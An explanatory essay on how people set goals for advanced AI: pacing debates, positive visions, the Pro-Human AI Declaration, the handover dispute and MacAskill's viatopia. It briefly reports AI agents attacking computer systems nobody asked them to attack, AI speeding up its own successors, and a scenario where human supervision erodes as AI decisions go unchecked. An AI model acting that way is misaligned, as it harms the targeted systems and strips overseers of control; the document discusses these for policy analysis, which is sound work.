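# Setting goals for advanced AI when people disagree about where it should lead

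## What it means to set a goal for advanced AI

Setting a goal for advanced AI means stating what the technology should bring about, what its developers should refuse to build, how fast they should work, or who should decide these things. Companies put such goals in their charters, governments in strategies and declarations, and campaigners in open letters. Using the word "goal" for all four causes confusion, because two people can agree completely on how fast to build AI and still want opposite things from it.

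Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models are called frontier labs. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, uses a stricter definition, superiority "across all domains". The computer scientist Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, pointed out that AI abilities are so uneven that machines will not overtake people at a single moment. A search engine, for example, has excellent recall but cannot plan. Anyone who writes "superintelligence" into a law or a pledge therefore has to say which abilities count.

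### From Asilomar to the slowdown dispute

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered AI researchers from universities and companies at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 points. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, the organisers polled attendees beforehand, drafted points from the answers, and kept only those that 90 per cent of the scientists agreed with. This threshold probably explains some of the wording. The signatories hold that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, and that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization", but they set no dates for these goals.

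Later campaigns were narrower. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025 it released a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute also counted eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of the US Congress among the signatories. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international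 effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Pacing, the deliberate setting of the speed of AI development, became an active political question on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay called for slower progress in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far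 as possible. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general direction within nine hours of the essay's publication.

Opposition came almost as fast. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the labs to slow down on their own and said that otherwise the plan was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. President Trump told reporters the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that each lab already has the incentive to move at a safe pace because it faces heavy liability for harm (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). Coordination also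 faced a legal obstacle. By 20 September, plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals were making much the same argument as Zuckerberg (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). Amodei had conceded in his essay that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. That support looked distant, with Congress divided and China following its own course on AI governance (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

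In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then, a White House accord on superintelligence had advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

### Five kinds of statement

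The participants in this dispute were often answering different questions. Their statements fall into five kinds. The waystation in the table is "viatopia", an idea MacAskill developed at the research organisation Forethought.

| Kind | What it settles | An example | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The end state that AI should bring about or serve | "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" | Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principle 14 |
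| Waystation | An intermediate state worth reaching whatever the final destination turns out to be | "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future" | MacAskill, for Forethought |
| Limit | A line that developers agree not to cross, at all or until stated conditions are met | "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence |
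| Speed | How fast developers should improve their systems | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Amodei |
| Procedure | Who chooses, and how | "society must have a say in how this technology is used" | Amodei |

A single document can set several kinds of goal. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a limit, but one of its two conditions for lifting the ban, strong public support, amounts to a procedure. Goals about speed can call for going faster or slower. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

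Separating the kinds of goal matters because people who agree on one may disagree on another. Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about speed. Bannon and Hinton signed a call for the same limit, but that doesn't imply that they want the same future.

### Five questions to ask of a goal

Whatever its kind, a goal guides action only as far as it answers some plain questions:

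- Is it specific?
- Can anyone tell whether it has been met?
- Who owns it, in the sense of having to answer for it?
- By when?
- What follows if it is missed?

The 2023 pause letter set a fairly specific goal. It named an activity, a threshold, the parties who should act and a minimum period, but no penalty. The September calls for pacing were less specific at first, and Berkowitz noted at the time that it was not yet clear whether the executives agreed on what "slow" meant.

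The sentence "AI should benefit all of humanity", which is close to OpenAI's official mission and to several of the Asilomar principles, is not specific. "Benefit" could mean income, health, freedom or something else, and "all" could mean each person or humanity on balance. If average income tripled while a tenth of the world lost its livelihood, the goal would be met on one reading and missed on the other. With no threshold, no observation could count as failure. The sentence names only "AI", so no company or ministry has to answer for the result. It also sets no date and no consequence for failure. It fails all five questions, which is a large part of why almost anyone can sign it.

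Fixing the goal takes five changes, and each would probably lose it some supporters. These losses are inferences from people's public statements, and nobody has tested them.

Russell gives a specific version, in which everyone on Earth sustainably reaches the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States. He admits that this level is somewhat arbitrary. World output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. This version loses the support of people who don't think a good future is mainly a matter of consumption. Russell himself worries about humanity becoming "progressively enfeebled" as machines take over running civilisation, and that world could still fully meet a target for living standards.

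Someone must choose a measure to check whether the goal has been met. Total output is an easy choice but a bad one. Divided equally among eight billion people, $750 trillion is roughly $94,000 each, but the total would be the same if a few companies or countries kept most of it, as Russell warns they may try to do. The share of people who live above the line is a better measure. It accounts for hoarding that leaves people below the line, but it sets no limit on how far the richest can pull ahead, so anyone who cares about relative standing has reason to stop supporting the goal.

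It is harder to agree on who should be responsible for meeting the goal. Critics of industry self-regulation would withdraw their support if the labs were responsible, and other countries would have little reason to join if the US government were. An international body would fit the Asilomar principles but would not appeal to a president who wants his own country to win.

The date set for a goal affects both its economic value and who will support it. Russell puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion, dividing a yearly gain of $674 trillion by a discount rate of 5 per cent. If the technology arrives gradually over twenty years, that value falls by about half, to $6.8 quadrillion. This is an economic case for an early deadline. But an early deadline pushes away people who think haste is the main danger, while a late one loses those who worry about the people who will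 die waiting. Amodei shares both concerns. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Finally, a consequence. Suppose the labs had to pay into a common fund whenever progress fell behind schedule. Companies that liked the original sentence because it cost them nothing would now object, and Zuckerberg could repeat that existing liability is enough. The finished goal might read:

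> By 2050, every person will have at least the standard of living that the 88th-percentile American had in 2022. Participating governments will measure progress with annual household surveys, and frontier labs will pay into a common fund for each year the number of people who have reached that standard falls behind schedule.

This passes all five questions. Judging by their stated positions, few of the people who argued over pacing in September 2026 would sign it.

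### Three ways to disagree about a destination

Vague wording hides different kinds of disagreement, which call for different remedies. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's guide to the factions, describes a debate among many competing voices and ideologies that don't split neatly into two camps.

People sometimes want different ends for AI. Serving all humanity and securing one country's dominance are different goals, even if some people believe the second leads to the first. Many people have no settled end in mind. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

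In other cases people want the same things but rank them differently. Amodei, Altman and Trump all say they value both safety and an American lead. Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead allows. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump accepts that there could be guardrails but puts the lead first. Such disputes at least leave room for bargaining, since each party can give up some of one good for more of another.

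People also disagree about who should decide, and a better description of the future does not help with that. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects that the head of the company currently winning the race should not set its pace. A signatory of the 2025 statement, writing in Asia Times, called superintelligence a strategic goal "determined by a privileged few". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection to the 2017 principles in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*. He observed that they do not settle how to balance conflicts between people's values, which leaves the public to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities.

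Better engineering would not remove these problems. Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would still need a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's, which he lists as an open problem. He also points out that preferences change with experience, so a machine built to serve people must serve either their current preferences or their future ones.

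### Race pressure, and what to decide first

Race pressure is the push to move faster or take less care because a rival might arrive first. It would disappear if the rival did, unlike the urgency of a researcher who hurries because patients are dying. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees of the competing companies, says that each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

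Competition between countries limits how much companies can slow down. Amodei reasons that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so a ten-month delay would lose a nine-month lead. Zuckerberg disputes that companies need to coordinate at all. His example is Meta, which held back its Muse agent for several months on safety grounds without waiting for anyone else. This shows that a lab can delay a product alone, but it is weaker evidence that a lab would slow its underlying research alone, which is harder to give up.

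Some critics think the debate about AI should start with target before speed, which means deciding what a technology is for before deciding how fast to build it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to "lead in AI": on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Without an answer, nobody can say how large a lead is enough or when the race is over. MacAskill worries that without a positive vision, markets and geopolitics will settle the outcome by default.

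Amodei comes closer to putting the question of speed first. He wants to slow down now, partly to give the public more time to deliberate. Yet he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for anyone to make good use of the extra time. So he, like MacAskill, wants a purpose before choosing a speed, but his is the more immediate one of making the models safe, while MacAskill asks what safe models would be for.

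## The case for describing a good future first

People who want to name a destination first usually start from MacAskill's worry that markets and geopolitics will otherwise determine it. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Joel Lehman, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave the small example of AI companion apps such as Replika. A company that tunes such an app to market demand may end up with a companion that says whatever makes users feel good and does little to connect them with other people, even if nobody at the company wants that result.

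Something similar may be happening on a larger scale. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of governing bodies and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who expected AI to rule humanity permanently and called this "not my preferred outcome". Teslo complains that the builders ask everyone to risk so much without giving a clear account of the future they are building. One lecture and one conversation are thin evidence about an industry, but they show people working towards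 an end they would not have picked.

Describing a good future also helps people weigh trade-offs. Suppose a school can buy an AI tutor that raises graduation rates or one that makes students better at thinking for themselves. If the school has decided that education is mainly for critical thinking, it can choose the second, whereas a promise to "use AI well" wouldn't help it choose. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman reason this way in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They start from the aim of maximising human empowerment and use it to argue both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

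The last argument is that warnings don't show people what to build. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on disorders such as depression and anxiety, and they made real progress. But a test for depression doesn't show what a good life consists of, so psychologists later developed separate theories and measures of wellbeing. Similarly, a lab's models could pass every test for dangerous behaviour and the lab might still not know what they should be for.

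Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers on the Effective Altruism Forum, go further, arguing that dwelling on catastrophe may help to cause it. They point out that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning of AI disaster, with getting him interested in AI. They add that AI models learn how AIs behave from what people write about them. This second point is more serious than the first, which rests on one man's career. Amodei raises it too in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on risks, where he writes that stories about AI rebellion in the training data could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour.

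### Three descriptions of a good future

Lehman and Amanda Ngo, a coach who previously worked on the research tool Elicit, set out to replace "unarguable but content-free phrases" about serving humanity. In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, published in The Gradient, they propose judging AI by its effect on human wellbeing. They admit that nobody has settled what wellbeing is. Some philosophers equate it with pleasure and others with getting what one wants. But they argue that people agree on many of its ingredients, such as close relationships and meaningful work, and that workable measures already exist. One is PERMA, the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement.

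They divide the work into deciding where to go, measuring how AI affects wellbeing, training models to support it, and deploying them for that purpose. The measurement plan is the most developed part. For personal autonomy, it would run on four levels:

- **Impact:** surveys ask users whether they feel empowered and able to achieve their goals.
- **Usage:** further questions establish whether people let AI take over tasks they find meaningful.
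- **Behaviour:** testers count how often a model asks a guiding question when it could simply give the answer.
- **Capability:** benchmarks check whether the model can judge a person's skill level at all.

If the levels are linked as Lehman and Ngo hope, a developer could trace a fall in users' autonomy back to something it can change in the model. Training is harder because developers often tune models on people's choices between two answers, which record what someone prefers in the moment. Developers can't wait decades to find out whether an answer improved someone's life, so they would need short-term proxies, such as the quality of a user's close relationships. Of the five questions a goal should answer, this proposal does best on whether anyone can tell that the goal has been met, but it names no responsible body, deadline or penalty.

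Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, is more definite about what the technology is for. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues that developers should stop "endlessly debating capabilities or timing" and think about purpose. By humanist superintelligence he means very advanced AI that serves people, tends to specialise in particular problems and has limited autonomy. He gives three applications: an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis, and cheap clean energy, which he predicts will arrive before 2040. For the medical case, he cites a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s diagnostic case challenges, while the best human doctors solved about 20 per cent. He thinks specialised systems like this are easier to contain.

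Suleyman insists that avoiding harm must come before acceleration. He also concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and that solving this will take coordination among companies and governments. So a developer that has chosen its purpose still faces pressure to race.

The best-known vision from a lab leader is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he imagined as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He covered health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. For each, he tried to work out how far extra intelligence would help, given that experiments take time and people must consent to change. In biology, he guessed that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and drive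 more than half of all progress, and that having many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as frequent.

His confidence falls as the essay goes on. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy, and he wrote that nobody had done a good job of envisioning an economy in which human labour no longer counts. His vision is therefore most detailed about curing disease, which almost everyone wants, and least detailed about power and income, where people disagree most.

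In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explained that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which both AI enthusiasts and safety advocates had oddly failed to do. He then turned to the dangers, but still promised "a hugely better world" beyond them. By September 2026 he was calling for slower progress, though he has kept the same goal.

### How a positive-vision exercise works

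A positive-vision exercise is a structured attempt to describe a good future with advanced AI and a path to it. The Future of Life Institute has run one as a worldbuilding contest, which Lehman and Ngo recommend for getting concrete pictures of society around mid-century. A more recent example is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, released in July 2026 after about a year of work. Plan A is a recommendation, unlike the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list".

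Methods vary, but an exercise of this kind can follow five steps.

1. **Fix a date.** A date stops authors from putting every solution in an indefinite future. In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040.
2. **Set constraints.** The authors decide what they may not assume. Amodei, for instance, ruled out instant transformation by listing things that intelligence alone cannot overcome quickly, including missing data, the fixed speed at which cells grow, and the laws of physics.
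3. **Describe daily life.** Details force choices that slogans hide. Anyone who writes about one school day in 2040 must decide whether the AI tutor gives the answer or asks another question, and whether the child still learns alongside other children.
4. **Work backwards to today.** If every child is to have a questioning tutor by 2040, developers need training data from good teachers years earlier. Before that, somebody has to build a test that rewards questioning over answering. In Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, so they have to act before then.
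5. **Test for plausibility.** People with relevant knowledge look for steps that could not happen. The AI Futures Project had a part-time consultant criticise its scenario, and it took up some of the suggestions. Amodei called his own essay a starting prompt and hoped that a group of experts would write a better version.

The fourth step gives an exercise most of its practical value because it turns a description of a good future into a list of tasks, each with someone responsible for it. It also shows how much depends on people who took no part in the exercise. Plan A, for example, needs an agreement between the US and Chinese governments. In an interview recorded by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) three weeks after the release, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was still discussing how the two might reach one.

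Officials use scenarios to plan for futures they may not want. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which is meant to help policymakers plan, includes a future in which the economy grows substantially while many workers lose their jobs and developers neglect safety in a race. Preparing for such a future is useful, but it leaves open which future the government should try to bring about.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

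The broadest recent attempt at a shared vision is the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin (2026) reports in the institute's 4 March announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, that the coalition wrote the declaration in several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, where it met in late January. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, helped coordinate the project. Supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as Bannon, the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

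The announcement lists no AI company among the supporters. Hardin gives no reason, but the coalition clearly defines itself against the industry. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls the movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley's race to replace humans, and under one principle AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. Inviting them to help write the principles would have been awkward. Their absence is also a drawback, because the people who would have to carry out most of the demands did not agree to them. According to the newspaper Dawn, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as doomerism that would cede ground to China.

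Dawn counted 34 principles, but the published text has 33, under five themes. The table sorts them by what they require. "Attain" covers conditions worth having, "safeguard" covers duties such as testing or legal liability, and "prevent" covers harms that must not happen, as well as bans.

| Theme | Attain | Safeguard | Prevent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
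| Avoiding concentration of power | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Protecting the human experience | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Human agency and liberty | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **All** | **8** | **10** | **15** | **33** |

Some of these classifications are borderline. For example, the principle on enfeeblement calls for systems that empower their users "rather than enfeeble" them, and it is counted here as something to attain. But reclassifying two or three principles would not change the pattern. Safeguards exist to stop harm, so about three-quarters of the declaration concerns prevention.

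The eight positive principles cover human control (two principles), shared prosperity, authentic value, democratic authority over major changes, trustworthy AI, power over personal data, and empowerment. None falls under "protecting the human experience", where a reader might most expect a description of a good life. The principles under that theme aim to protect family, friendship and childhood from AI, and leave people to decide how to live those parts of their lives. This may be why the coalition held together, since Bannon and Nader can agree that chatbots should not exploit children much more easily than they could agree on how to raise children.

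### Should people ever hand decisions to AI?

The declaration's first principle is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It doesn't specify which decisions they should delegate, and AI leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that AI drives more safely. Similarly, they argue, if AI becomes better than anyone at curing disease or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control starts to look irrational, or even unethical. Critics see a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI",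 and Altman had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

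Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he wants AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that he accused the coverage of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, quotes him calling the first "a terrible idea". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he thinks more autonomy for AI in tasks such as driving or drug design is often desirable and will save many lives. But he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs, or to keep AI from building more powerful AI on its own.

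Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic.

Amodei's distinction accounts for most of those remarks, since driving a car is not governing. It fits less well with a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. Deciding who gets what is a large part of government. Amodei was not proposing this economy. He offered it as one possibility among several and warned that all of them had many possible problems, but it falls on the side of the distinction that he now rejects.

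*Four visions of Transformative AI success*, an essay on what different AI researchers are working towards, raises the harder problem that no sharp line separates AIs that help people from AIs that act on their own. People who let their systems make fast decisions for reasons they can't follow will outcompete people who check, so human supervision could shrink almost to nothing. Each step would look like an AI completing a task, and nobody would have voted to hand over control.

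Few leaders of AI companies now defend a handover in public, and Altman has called it a "terrible idea". Others are more open to it. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She also considers Plan A, one of the most detailed positive visions of 2026, to be the most concrete account available of a handover, the outcome that the company leaders say they oppose.

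### Vague, partial and good for business

Critics have three main complaints about positive visions. The first is that they are vague. Amodei made a version of this complaint himself when he accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without building their products any differently. Constantin reports that Suleyman sided with Amodei.

Lehman and Ngo answer that a vision should be precise enough to turn into code or law, which is why they want to measure wellbeing. They acknowledge that measures can go wrong. If a wellbeing score left out autonomy, a developer could raise it by building an AI that keeps people contented and makes their choices for them. Lehman and Ngo therefore want many different measures, open to revision, and they don't want developers to optimise for them directly. But they also want wellbeing benchmarks because labs compete to improve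 their benchmark scores. A lab would probably have to treat a score as a target to compete on it. Their reply shows that visions can be less vague, but it doesn't yet show that making them precise is safe.

The second complaint is that visions reflect their authors. Rudolf and Florence illustrate life after scarcity with the French bourgeoisie, the Victorian upper class, the Burning Man festival and successful startup founders in the San Francisco Bay Area. Few people outside those circles would pick the same examples. Amodei hoped in 2024 for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep their advantage over their rivals, a goal the Chinese government would be unlikely to share. Visions can also conflict while using the same words. Suleyman wants everyone to have an AI companion that supports human connection and never replaces it. The Pro-Human coalition also wants AI to serve people, but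 its preamble lists replacing human companions among the things to avoid.

Lehman and Ngo would let communities adapt AI systems to their own values, for instance by giving a model a different written set of principles in each place. This could work for AI tutors, since one town's choice need not affect the next. But it cannot settle whether anyone should build superintelligence, because everyone would live with the result. The other remedy is to have more people help write the description of a good future. The declaration suggests a drawback to this, since its very broad coalition agreed mostly on things to prevent.

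Finally, a vision can work as an advertisement. Suleyman's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Microsoft AI and mentioning its new computing cluster. Amodei said he wrote so little about AI's benefits before 2024 partly because AI companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists". But he argues that people need hope as well as fear to put aside their squabbles, which justifies having a vision but doesn't make a company the right author.

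One way to tell a plan from a sales pitch is to ask what its author would have to give up. Plan A, which comes from a non-profit, would postpone superintelligence by a decade. Suleyman's limits on autonomy could require Microsoft to give up some products if it kept to them. *Machines of Loving Grace* calls for democracies to build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries, which would require an American AI company to give up very little.

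## The case for aiming at a good intermediate state

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed that society aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it could steer well towards whatever future it later judged best. He offers this as a way around the dispute over whose vision of the future to follow, since it doesn't require describing a final destination. He compares society to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know to climb to higher ground and look around.

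The proposal starts from the failure of utopianism, the attempt to design an ideal society and aim directly for it. Writers since Plato have described perfect societies that now look oppressive, and MacAskill expects today's designs to look just as bad in the future. This history is good evidence against complete designs for a society, but weaker evidence against modest goals, such as eradicating smallpox, which still look good decades later.

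A common alternative is to name no ideal and fix problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but thinks it will fail when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. Fixes can conflict, since curing disease sooner is a reason to speed AI up and improving safety is a reason to slow it down. Popper advised fighting the most urgent evils first, which gives a rough ranking but no way to weigh a certain harm now against a small chance of a far larger one later.

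MacAskill also defines viatopia formally. He assigns a value of 1 to a best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 0.5. Suppose a society has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a future worth 0.9 and otherwise ends up with one worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it qualifies. If the other 40 per cent led to a future worth −0.2, the expected value would be 0.46 and the society would not qualify.

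The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. Nobody can consult such an observer, so in practice people would have to judge a society by conditions that are easier to observe.

### Goods that any society would want

To find those conditions, MacAskill borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. A would-be monk and a would-be racing driver, for example, both need free choice of occupation. Societal primary goods are useful to a whole society, whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list has five of these goods and five conditions that help a society to steer.

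| Societal primary goods | Conditions for steering well |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Many different futures remain possible |
| Scientific knowledge and technological capability | People can reflect on their values and want to |
| Coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition | Better arguments win out over time |
| The ability to gain from trade | Decision-making helps people achieve what they value |
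| Very low catastrophic risk | Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements |

The argument that wealth and technology help people pursue almost any goal is weaker for societies than for individuals. A person who becomes rich can spend the money on their own plans, but a rich society may spend it on plans that some of its members hate. A minority that expects to lose every vote has little reason to want its opponents to have better technology.

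This makes the distribution of power important. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that he strongly favours spreading power widely, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and would be less likely to reflect on them. He hopes that groups with different values will trade. People who care about Earth's biosphere could look after nearby resources while people who want as many happy lives as possible settle other star systems, and both might get almost everything they want. He expects trade to bring smaller gains to groups that want the same resources for rival kinds of happiness. His biggest worry is blackmail, in which someone threatens to do what others hate unless those others meet a demand.

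### The argument from lock-in

Choosing a waystation is urgent only if people will soon make choices that later generations cannot undo. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which is malleable while hot but may later set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this picture: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that plasticity gives way to rigidity over the course of history.

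Advanced AI somewhat strengthens the third claim. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might turn against them. But Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in power without the backing of the public or wider elites.

In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill argues that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". He takes as his model the US Constitutional Convention, which set up procedures for debate and later change when it could have put one family in power permanently. Such procedures can also protect a moral error. The delegates barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the slave trade.

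### The long reflection

Viatopia grew out of the long reflection, an idea that MacAskill developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In one interview, MacAskill said he was looking for a goal that people with very different values could share. He suggested that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before anyone settled the stars. He said that for a civilisation that might last billions of years, this is like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

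MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own ideals and anyone may leave. MacAskill also thinks that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long in calendar time.

Ord pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, whereas viatopia is a goal for the society that comes after it. He made this point in July 2026 in reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), which argues that people need more than time to think because they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, don't realise it, and are easy to manipulate. Dai proposes that humanity spend a long time correcting these flaws before it builds very powerful technology. Ord accepted most of this and called the two proposals parts of the same thing. But if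 Dai is right, a society could have everything in the left-hand column of MacAskill's table and still steer badly.

### Agreeing without sharing an end

Political theorists have long studied how people with different ultimate aims can live under the same rules. Rawls called his answer an overlapping consensus. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, a liberal because people should run their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Each has moral reasons for supporting it, so each should keep supporting it even after gaining enough power to abandon it. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it.

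The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a kind of agreement that is easier to reach, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle a practical question without settling the theory behind it. Judges, for example, may agree on who should win a case but not on why. The Pro-Human AI Declaration looks like an agreement of this kind, since its backers share demands about AI companies and little else. Such agreements give limited guidance in new cases because the parties have no shared reasoning to apply to them. This is a serious drawback for superintelligence, which would bring many new cases quickly.

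Viatopia would be safest as an overlapping consensus, which each side supports on the basis of its own values. A deal between the United States and China to keep catastrophic risk low might begin as a modus vivendi, a compromise each side accepts because it doesn't expect to win. The deal would then be in danger as soon as one side thought it could win.

### Directions that hold from many starting points

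Bostrom and colleagues look for directions of change that people can agree on without agreeing on a final goal. They call their method a "vector field", after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a political or moral position, and its arrow represents how the prospect of superintelligence should change that position.

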